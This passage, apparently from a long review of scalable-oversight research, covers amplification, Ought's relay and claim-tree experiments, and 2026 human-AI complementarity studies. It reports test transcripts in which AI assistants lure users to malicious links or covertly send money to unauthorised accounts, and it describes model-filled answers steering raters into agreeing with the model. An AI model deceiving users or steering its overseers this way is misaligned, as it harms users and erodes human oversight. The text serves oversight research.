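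The search can also produce attacks, because it selects from an enormous range of texts for one that people find plausible and that steers their answers. Even a few pages of background are far more than a low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see. If such overseers read z in pieces, they lose the tacit knowledge they would use to judge whether it is plausible. Wei Dai's dilemma about outside experts therefore applies to the text as well.

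One reader also objected that a model trained on human answers and then used on ten times as many questions could give a single disastrous answer, and that training would probably never reveal the fault. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and needs a separate safeguard against rare failures. The method is also competitive only if finding z is nearly as easy as fitting a model directly to the data, and he expected it to be harder.

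Some tests have examined whether language models can write down what they learn from examples. On simple number functions and a small invented language, models that inferred a rule and then followed it did better than models that only saw the examples. When models translated real languages with little written material, wrong rules held them back. These tests did not have people judge whether the rules were plausible, so they cover only part of the method.

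Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, restated the problem without tying it to any one solution. Suppose a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to make it report that information. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is still unclear whether debate or amplification works for research tasks that are hard to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production.

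### Experts who can only rule things out

A more modest approach divides the judging among specialists without splitting up the task itself. A cardiologist, for example, can often rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such negative judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right on questions that no single expert can answer.

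Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. If *q* is the share of rejected options that the AI system avoided choosing, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)*q* − (K − 2).

For example, suppose a system is right on 70% of questions with four options. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it picked the option the specialist ruled out. It therefore picks a ruled-out option 10% of the time, so *q* is 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

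A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections as correct answers to be equally precise. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times for a system that answers 20% of 16-option questions correctly.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on small OpenAI models, using standard multiple-choice tests. The table compares accuracy measured with the full answer key to two estimates. The first uses only rejections, including the extra ones the formula requires, and the second combines rejections with a smaller set of correct answers.

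| Test | Full answer key | Rejections only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The combined estimate came within a point of the answer key except on GPQA, which has few questions. The method did much worse on 496 Japanese financial reports, which the model had to sort into 16 industries. Dividing the reports in the expected proportions gives 31 correct answers and 465 rejections. The correct answers alone put the model's accuracy at 19%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The rejections gave a less precise estimate, despite being fifteen times as numerous, and put accuracy at 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points.

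Rejections can also guide the design of AI systems. Yin and colleagues used them as a score in two programs that search for good ways to arrange calls to a language model. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on tests of science, mathematics and medical classification. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

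The experiments involved no specialists. The researchers generated the rejections from the answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields would overlap. If specialists rejected the correct option 5% of the time, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 67%. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form, for instance by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a fault could have come from their part.

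The specialists can still use their tacit knowledge because they read the whole case and judge it as they normally would. Reading the whole case also exposes them to any attack hidden in it. The method only limits a corrupted specialist's output to a single "yes" or "no".

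## Experiments in which people divide a task among themselves

Secure querying is practical only if a group can complete a task even though each member sees only part of it. In 2018, Ought began testing whether people can work this way.

The factored cognition hypothesis, as Ought tested it, is that people can solve hard thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into parts until every part is self-contained and easier than the original. A part is self-contained if somebody can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem and doesn't know that it concerns physics should be able to solve each part. Ordinary teams don't meet this condition. An engineer who designs a battery for an electric car, for example, knows that it is for a car and can ask the people designing the rest of the car about it.

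### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and working code. The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code, and the relay continued until somebody computed the right answer. The website could check answers automatically.

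In one of the simpler puzzles, players have to work out how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are more than 190 million, so nobody can list them by hand. A player might notice that a sum of 100 using numbers up to 10 either contains a 10, in which case the rest is a sum of 90 using numbers up to 10, or is a sum of 100 using numbers up to 9. This rule turns the puzzle into filling in a table, and "write code that fills in this table" is a self-contained task, because the next player can do it without seeing the puzzle.

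Most players would not have time to both understand a puzzle and contribute something useful, so Ought expected them to depend on subtasks that earlier players had prepared. But the rules did not require anyone to prepare subtasks, because Ought wanted to see what methods people would find for themselves.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems. The chain grew to more than five people on 25 of these. After 48 hours of work, the programmers had solved four problems.

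### Why the slowdown is unknown

A single player would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these problems. Dividing 48 hours by four solutions gives 12 hours each, which would make the relay 8 to 36 times slower than working alone. This overstates the slowdown, because the 48 hours also include the work on the 36 unsolved problems.

Most of those 36 received too little work to be solved by any method with much overhead. An interim count by Ought recorded 281 turns on the 40 problems, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. One person working alone might need that long to solve one, so if the relay had been only twice as slow, many of the problems would still have been unfinished when the experiment ended.

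The players also differed greatly in skill, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time. Most had little practice at working in a relay. They usually needed several turns to learn that making a small contribution and handing over clearly helped more than rushing towards the answer. Ought did not carefully compare the relays with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

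The count of four might also overstate the evidence that dividing the task worked, because some of the relay's solutions may have come from one person working alone. According to one participant's account, later retold by a critic of the method, progress mostly did not accumulate, and a solution tended to come when one strong player ignored the notes and did the whole problem in a single turn.

### What players passed on

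The individual chains are more informative than the total.

| Problem | Length of chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved, with each player building on the last |
| Empty Chairs | 7 people | Unsolved, with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Unsolved, but wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 people | Unsolved, with one wrong line of code |

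The chain of 41 players worked on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The code kept a record of which digits had appeared so far, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The program still ran but gave the wrong final count, so a player had to understand both the puzzle and the code to find the mistake. Nobody did so in their ten minutes, and the line was still there at the end of the chain, after nearly seven hours of work in total.

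Notes caused a different problem. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the whole turn. On another puzzle, players spent several turns just cleaning up the document. Some began to label or cross out their notes so that others would know what to skip.

The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a definite step to carry out. One puzzle needed a fast function for checking whether a number is prime, which a competent programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, similarly concluded that the person dividing a problem should first decide what each part must return. Ought also found it helpful when players wrote tests for the parts. Such tests might have caught the bug in the long chain.

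These successes fit the hypothesis, but they all depended on somebody understanding the puzzle well enough to see that it needed a primality test. Wei Dai's objection was about this step. The relay had no way to produce that understanding when acquiring it took more than ten minutes.

Relay did not test security. It limited how long each player could read, but not how much or what. In the terms used earlier, the players were high-bandwidth overseers who each worked for a very short time. Anyone could have put a misleading argument in the notes, and every later player would have been free to read it.

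### Dividing questions into trees

Ought's other software, Mosaic, came closer to Christiano's scheme. A question sits at the top of a tree, and a participant who receives it can answer it or write subquestions for other people. Each question has its own workspace, and a participant sees only one question at a time, not the rest of the tree. Text in square brackets becomes a pointer, as in meta-execution.

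In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each workspace. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, described Ought's early experiments as small and limited to people who knew the research background.

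A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, which is 6 to 24 times as long. The ratio is higher in hours of labour if several people worked at once. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also warned that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

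The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and 400 out. This is a small step towards the low-bandwidth overseer. Four hundred characters is roughly 65 words, which at five bits a word allows more than 10⁹⁰ different inputs, far more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano already considered unsafe.

To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that plainly could be divided further and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. A completed tree therefore shows only that the group could manage the parts it worked on, and relies on the organisers' judgment that the rest were easy.

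### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to choose between answers that experts had produced. For example, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request for the nouns in a sentence, instead of listing the nouns.

Ought gave four reasons for having people judge answers instead of producing them. First, experts, including AI systems trained in the ordinary way, can already answer many questions, so a group doesn't need to rebuild their abilities from small pieces. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Third, producing answers to interesting questions required enormous trees. Once oracles covered most of a tree and an adversary chose which part to examine, the experiment was close to a test of judging. Fourth, a system that cannot imitate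 a demonstration perfectly needs some measure of which imperfect attempts are better, and judgments can provide that measure.

The first reason matters most for competitiveness, because the expert keeps the tacit knowledge, as in debate, and the restricted group only has to tell good work from bad. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) illustrates this with a choice between glasses and laser eye surgery. The person asking cannot tell which expert's advice is better, but they can read ten online posts about the surgery and see which of two lists of concerns matches the posts. Answers to several such questions help them judge which concerns are relevant, and then which advice is better.

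The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork*. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts could not lie about what the text said or where it said it. Each question produced two rival answers, which went to a new judge, who could ask six more questions.

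Trees of this kind can grow quickly. If every judge used all six questions, three levels would contain 258 questions. In an extreme case reported by Ought, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months on a tree with 42 subquestions and did not reach an answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path, as debaters do.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited the rules and the album reviews. Ought therefore decided that its staff would have to design strategies in advance. Participants also made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same question to several people and let them vote. By late 2019 it had not shown that honest experts won reliably. Unlike Relay, these experiments included an adversary, but the adversary was trying to win an argument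 about a review, not to corrupt the judge.

### What small groups can show

Some researchers thought Relay had only confirmed what companies already demonstrate. One critic argued in 2022 that anyone who had worked in an office for a few years would have predicted the result. Another, who had designed hardware in teams of about ten, recalled that everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else. A fault in a laser might be easiest to fix in software, but only someone who understood both would notice that. He expected a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely.

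Wei Dai was sceptical of Christiano's scheme for other reasons, but he doubted that firms were good evidence against it. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms to conflicting interests among the people in them, and copies of one helpful overseer would not have such conflicts. The first critic replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who got on well and wanted the same thing.

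In a different defence, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had never expected a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook, and did not think Ought had either. From early on, Ought had discussed much larger trees, stored strategies and automatic division of questions. If each member can consult two others, a tree with 100 levels has about 10³⁰ members. Each round of amplification and distillation adds a level, so developers could train the equivalent of this tree in about a hundred rounds if distillation copied perfectly.

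Shah had made this defence before anyone played Relay. He considered a puzzle that its proposer expected would take one person five hours, and predicted that a relay would need more than 250 hours and 1,500 players. But a 45-minute puzzle had seemed much more feasible to him, and Ought's puzzles were about that length. He believed that players who agreed on a method beforehand could have done significantly better, though he was not very confident.

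No experiment with people could count against an appeal to enormous trees, but a smaller test could count against amplification. Amplification requires a group of ten-minute players to do better than one person who has ten minutes, not to match one who has 90, because otherwise the next model has nothing new to learn from. The three players who solved Prize Strings may well have passed this test. Ought did not measure how many of its puzzles a single player could solve in ten minutes, so it is unknown whether its groups generally did better than a single player.

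A narrow case provides some support for reusing stored strategies. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program that saves the steps a person takes to answer a question and reuses them. After he worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate any other expression without him. So a few saved answers can be enough for arbitrary computation. But Elkins was following a known algorithm, and there is no known algorithm for understanding an album review. Automatic division was also weak at the time. A language model that Ought trained on human examples of dividing estimation questions matched the human steps 15% of the time.

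Another possible defence is that ordinary understanding is already built from small steps. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Rafael Harth (2020) set out to use mathematics and introspection to study what Ought was studying by experiment. In the essays that followed, he observed that few people can multiply 12 by 17 in one step. They work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and then add 170 and 34. He concluded that hard thinking always consists of producing smaller problems and solving them.

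Harth became more pessimistic as he worked this out. A person thinking alone switches constantly between asking and answering, and each answer suggests a better question, while a member of a group has time for only a few questions. In his simplified model, every answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so after *t* questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. A group member who gains 10% from each answer and has time for 20 questions ends up with about seven times their initial understanding. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each answer (0.01%), but can consider 100,000 questions, ends up with about 22,000 times their initial understanding.

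The group member could ask others what to ask next, but to get a good reply, the member would have to put everything learned so far into the message. Information is also lost in the replies, because a helper who comes across something more important than the question they received will send back only the answer. In Relay, where people tried to pass on everything, the documents ran to ten pages.

The formula is an assumption that nobody has checked against data, and it treats the members' abilities as fixed. Repeated distillation should improve those abilities, so later members would gain more from each question. Shah also objected that Harth had ruled out brute force. A group of a billion or more members could try a great many questions without knowing in advance which were good. Both objections depend on distillation working well over many rounds, and experiments with people alone cannot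 test whether it does.

Harth made a testable prediction, giving an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a group solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if every member was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the essays, he would have put it at 50% to 60%. By August 2022, Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides questions about scientific papers into smaller ones. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that month, its staff said choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing a method. When an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether a simpler task would have worked or the method was at fault.

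## Experiments in which people judge one part at a time

Judging one step of an argument is easier than dividing a task, if someone else has already written the argument out in steps. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones this way. Each judge saw a single step and had not read the text the claim was about, whereas a judge in a debate usually follows the whole exchange. In two larger studies from 2026, a language model divided the tasks and people answered or checked the parts.

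### Claim trees

The texts were Roger Ebert film reviews of up to about 5,000 characters. An expert from Ought's staff read a review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. In both cases the expert then argued for the claim in a tree, with a few subclaims supporting the claim and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

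Ought made three versions of every tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, one group of judges saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Other judges each saw one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. Only depth 2 tested judging in parts, because at depth 1 each judge saw the whole argument.

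At least four people judged each step. Ought pooled their answers by taking a percentile and checking whether it was above a threshold. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails with a threshold of 50%. A lower percentile gives more weight to the judges who doubt the step.

Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which the group accepts a claim only if every step passes. Suppose a claim rests on three subclaims, and the pooled judgments of the four steps are 80%, 75%, 70% and 20%. The average is 61%, but the group rejects the claim because the last step fails. Ought preferred a strict rule because it mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

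### How well the judges did

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments at every step. Of these, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the group sorted correctly.

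| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 10 | 1 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. This tuning can produce high precision even when judges have no evidence. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. Their median answer was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The tuned settings still gave perfect precision, because they accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

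At depth 2, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest judgment, so any judge could in effect veto a claim by rating one of its steps below about 23%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision falls to 0.60, recall rises to 0.50 and accuracy falls to 0.59. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

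One result depends less on the tuning. When the 25th percentile of the judgments is used as a step's rating, nine of the 25 false claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. If the judges could not tell true claims from false ones, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. People who see one step can therefore sometimes recognise a bad one.

Whether dividing the argument helped is less clear. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 gained one true claim and removed one false one, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths really differed. Some judges at depth 2 also had slightly more text. Most of the improvement over guessing came from letting people see quotations.

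### Disagreement between judges

The judges disagreed widely about most steps, whereas Ought had expected occasional mistakes that pooling would smooth out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Such tasks are hardest to supervise when people's judgment is also wrong in a consistent direction. Averaging judgments can reduce scatter, but it cannot remove an error that most judges share. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, so their average rating was above 50% for most steps, including steps whose claims the experts considered false. A very low percentile therefore worked better than an average.

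Ought hoped that deeper trees would make each step simpler and the results more reliable, and set a depth of five as a goal. If steps keep dividing at the same rate as in the experiment, a tree that deep would have about 150 steps. The weakest-link rule accepts a claim only if every step passes, so even judges who passed each sound step 99% of the time would accept a fully sound argument only about 22% of the time. Deeper trees therefore need either much more reliable judges or a more forgiving rule, which would let through more false claims.

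### Evidence spread through a text

Ought also read the trees that the group got wrong when the 25th percentile was used with a threshold of 50%. At that setting, nine false claims passed and twelve true claims failed.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from a review, in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations will probably conclude that the activists are teenagers. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Several remarks in the review make this clear, such as the mention that one activist is a college graduate, but no short passage does so alone.

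Ought describes the pattern as a claim that looks more than 60% likely given the quotations alone but less than 10% likely given the whole review. If each remark about the characters' ages halves the odds that they are at school, one remark lowers a probability of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) to 43%, two lower it to 27%, and it takes four to bring it below 10%. If the expert writing the rebuttal can fit only one or two remarks into 200 characters, the claim will look doubtful to the judge but not clearly false.

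The two supporting quotations also mislead for the same reason, although they look like separate pieces of evidence. A judge who takes "kids" literally will take "brats" literally too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing ways of dividing up oversight have no good method for combining evidence with linked errors like these.

Another false claim passed because judges didn't notice that supporting evidence was missing. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim was that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, and others were about the film's politics. Together they seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was pleased with the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. The expert writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, and no quotation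 can show that evidence is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

True claims can fail for a similar reason. One reviewer showed approval of a film by sympathetically retelling a series of the main character's small misfortunes. The paragraph as a whole is plainly favourable, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence. Ought counted six true claims whose evidence was too indirect for a small tree. The experts' mistakes in building the trees also contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

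Ought proposed letting experts make claims in their rebuttals instead of only quoting. An expert could then write "the reviewer treats these characters as adults" and support this with several of the reviewer's remarks. This might solve the problem with the activists, because the expert has read the whole review and knows what to point out. But it requires an honest expert who can put the difficulty into words, so it would help less where the expert's knowledge is tacit.

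A judge of a subclaim saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals. A judge of the top step saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Each judge could therefore see roughly 65 to 100 words, far more than the sentence or two that Christiano's scheme allows. Ought had few participants, so some judged several steps of the same tree. It asked them whether they had learned anything from the other steps, and left out their judgments if they had.

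Ought's staff argued for claims about a film that they believed to be false, but nobody tried to corrupt the judges. The staff also chose which claims to argue for, and had instructions to pick ones that suited a depth-2 tree, so the results may not hold for claims that somebody else picks.

### Sending the uncertain parts to people

Ought's experts had to build every tree by hand. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave this work to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They aimed to use people only where the model needed help.

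1. The model divides a question into subtasks, answers each one and states its confidence.
2. If its confidence in an answer is below 80%, a person has to answer that subtask. The person may also correct the other answers.
3. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into about nine subtasks and send about a fifth of them to people. They used questions where the model had been least confident, and report results for 122 of them. They compared the final answers with the model's own answers and with those of people who had worked without subtasks. The human figures below are majority votes.

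| Questions | Number | People without subtasks | With subtasks | Model alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long texts) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% | 32.6% |
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 48.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
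| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% | about 5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% | 20.0% |

People working with subtasks scored 25 points higher on long texts, 18 higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 higher on looking up facts than people working without them. There were so few questions that these gains amount to four, two and two extra correct answers. With subtasks, people got five fewer right on GPQA Diamond, nine fewer on deception and one fewer on BIG-Bench, so the total number of correct answers fell from 43 to 36. The paper's introduction reports no change on deception, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero.

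The gain on long texts is almost no evidence about human judgment, because the model answered nearly all of the subtasks itself and got the same score as when it worked alone. The fact-lookup questions are better evidence. Each question, such as who took up a post in the year that two other things happened, depends on several facts. The model was unsure of particular facts, people could look each one up, and the combined answers scored higher than either people or the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two correct answers were about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and angles in a textile. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks gave people a place to start searching.

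Splitting the science questions into subtasks worked badly because most of them required someone to consider several technical constraints at once. On some, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask and sent none to a person, but its final answer was still wrong. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss from using subtasks. By mistake, the correct answer to every GPQA question was listed first, and people chose the first option more often there than elsewhere, which could have raised the score of those who answered without subtasks.

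### Deception that no part reveals

In the deception questions, people read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one set, an assistant posing as a tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe. In a second, an agent does a routine job while secretly carrying out a harmful one. In the third, an assistant may be arguing for a false answer.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why every answer was wrong. In one transcript, the tutor tries to make the user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats out. In another, an agent handling payments moves money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered all of them confidently, and sent none to a person. No subtask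 in either case was about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model divided up the topic of the conversation and left out the question people were supposed to answer.

Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right, so a score of zero probably means that the final answers did not address the question at all. If the model had addressed the question and been misled, it should still have been right about some of the honest transcripts, which made up about a third of the full sets.

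The people in this study had enough information but no subtask in which to report what they noticed. The interface showed them the original question next to the subtasks, and people who worked without subtasks had judged nine of the same 17 transcripts correctly. A low-bandwidth overseer lacks both the subtask and the information, because that overseer could not read the transcript.

Asking people only about the parts where a model is unsure makes this worse. Across all the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. These questions made up 19% of the main test but accounted for 28 of the 85 cases in which people were right and the model was wrong. People were especially good at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing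 suspicious links. But because the model was usually confident, people received only about 5% of the subtasks on deception questions, compared with 20% overall.

A group may still be able to detect deception without anybody reading the whole transcript. An unapproved payment looks ordinary until someone compares it with what the user asked for, but "did the user approve a payment to this account?" is still a small question. Xu and colleagues suggest asking of each section whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Questions like these should reveal an act that conflicts with one instruction, but they may not reveal gradual steering, where each message is a natural reply to the one before it. Gradual steering is closer to the case of the high-school activists, because the evidence is spread over the whole text and each piece is weak.

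The deceptive assistants in the transcripts were trying to fool their users or an automatic monitor. Nobody tried to attack the raters, and the study didn't limit how much of a question they could read.

### Help that makes people agree with the model

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version on a much larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Topics included facts, bias, deception and whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. Rishub Jain led both studies, and the new method was partly a response to the failure on deception. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, now had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. It also answered every subtask several times and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. Where it was confident, the rater saw its answer filled in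 and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining subtasks and reviewed the final answer.

Accuracy on deception did not collapse this time. On a set of transcripts from the same source as the money-transfer example, it rose from about 61% to 71.7%, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the raters may just have agreed with it more. On a set of possible lies by AI systems, accuracy went from 46.9% to 48.0%, no better than chance. Stating the objective may have kept the question from getting lost, but these results do not show that people who work through subtasks can detect deception well.

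Accuracy over all the questions rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 points where Gemini was right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong. The table shows these changes for 1,000 typical questions from the study.

| | Correct where the model was right (634 questions) | Correct where the model was wrong (366 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
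| People with subtask help | 565 | 80 | 645 |

An overseer is useful mainly for the 366 questions that the model gets wrong. People working without help would have corrected 132 of those errors, and people with help only 80. If somebody could always tell whether to believe the person or the model, the two together would get 766 questions right if the person worked without help, but only 714 with it. Subtask help therefore made the raters better at answering questions but worse at supervising the model. On unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

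Much of the improvement in overall accuracy also came from a small part of the test. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points on 120 questions about bias, which make up only 3% of the total but account for at least 36 of the roughly 79 extra correct answers. Shi and colleagues also found that raters often took much longer without becoming more accurate.

### How a filled-in answer can steer a rater

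When the model has already filled in a plausible answer, the rater only has to decide whether to object to it, rather than form their own view. Raters mostly reviewed the model's work on CulturalBench, a set of 1,227 questions about different cultures. Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater.

In one question, raters judged which of two replies would be preferred by a user who had asked about harmful effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and all three people who worked without help chose it. The answers filled in for Gemini's subtasks were that the user's message didn't mention a film, that the reply with the film question therefore contained an irrelevant or invented reference, and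 that the other reply was better. All three people who saw these subtasks chose the other reply.

Each step looks reasonable on the evidence shown. But the message came from a longer conversation that neither the raters nor the model could see, and the film may well have come up earlier. Shi and colleagues therefore do not treat the raters' choice as a mistake in reasoning. The example still shows how a series of small answers can look like careful analysis when each one repeats the model's own preference.

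Filled-in answers can also mislead people on questions the model would have answered correctly. Gemini correctly answered a question about the birth years of Danish film-makers, but the three raters saw only its answers to some of the subtasks. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and ended up with a different wrong director.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Only 13 people answered the bias questions without help, compared with 32 who had subtasks, so much of the apparent gain there could come from who took part. On CulturalBench, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because of how they had typed them, but almost none from people with subtasks. Once the researchers fixed this, most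 of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that set disappeared.

Differences between the groups are a less convincing explanation for the loss of corrections. A weaker or less careful group should have done worse on all the questions, but the people with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following the model. A different form of help, in which another model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, had much the same effect, and accuracy where that model was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Xu and colleagues did not find this pattern with their own subtasks, but they had only 122 questions, and the differences they measured could easily be due to chance.

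Further support comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and tried ten forms of help from another model. When people saw that model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they became more accurate and were misled less often. The best system used the model's verdict where the model was confident and gave the other sentences to people, along with this evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. Raters who see evidence without a verdict still have to reach their own conclusion, a step that a filled-in answer removes.

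However, as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pointed towards an answer became harmful. A project that uses the same overseers for months would therefore have to keep testing whether its way of presenting questions still helps them.

As in the earlier study, Shi and colleagues showed raters the question together with its subtasks, and there was no attacker. Corrections were still lost, even though the model was meant only to help. Keeping the questions small would not prevent this, because a filled-in "yes" is only one word.

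## What it costs to train models for piecewise or easy checking

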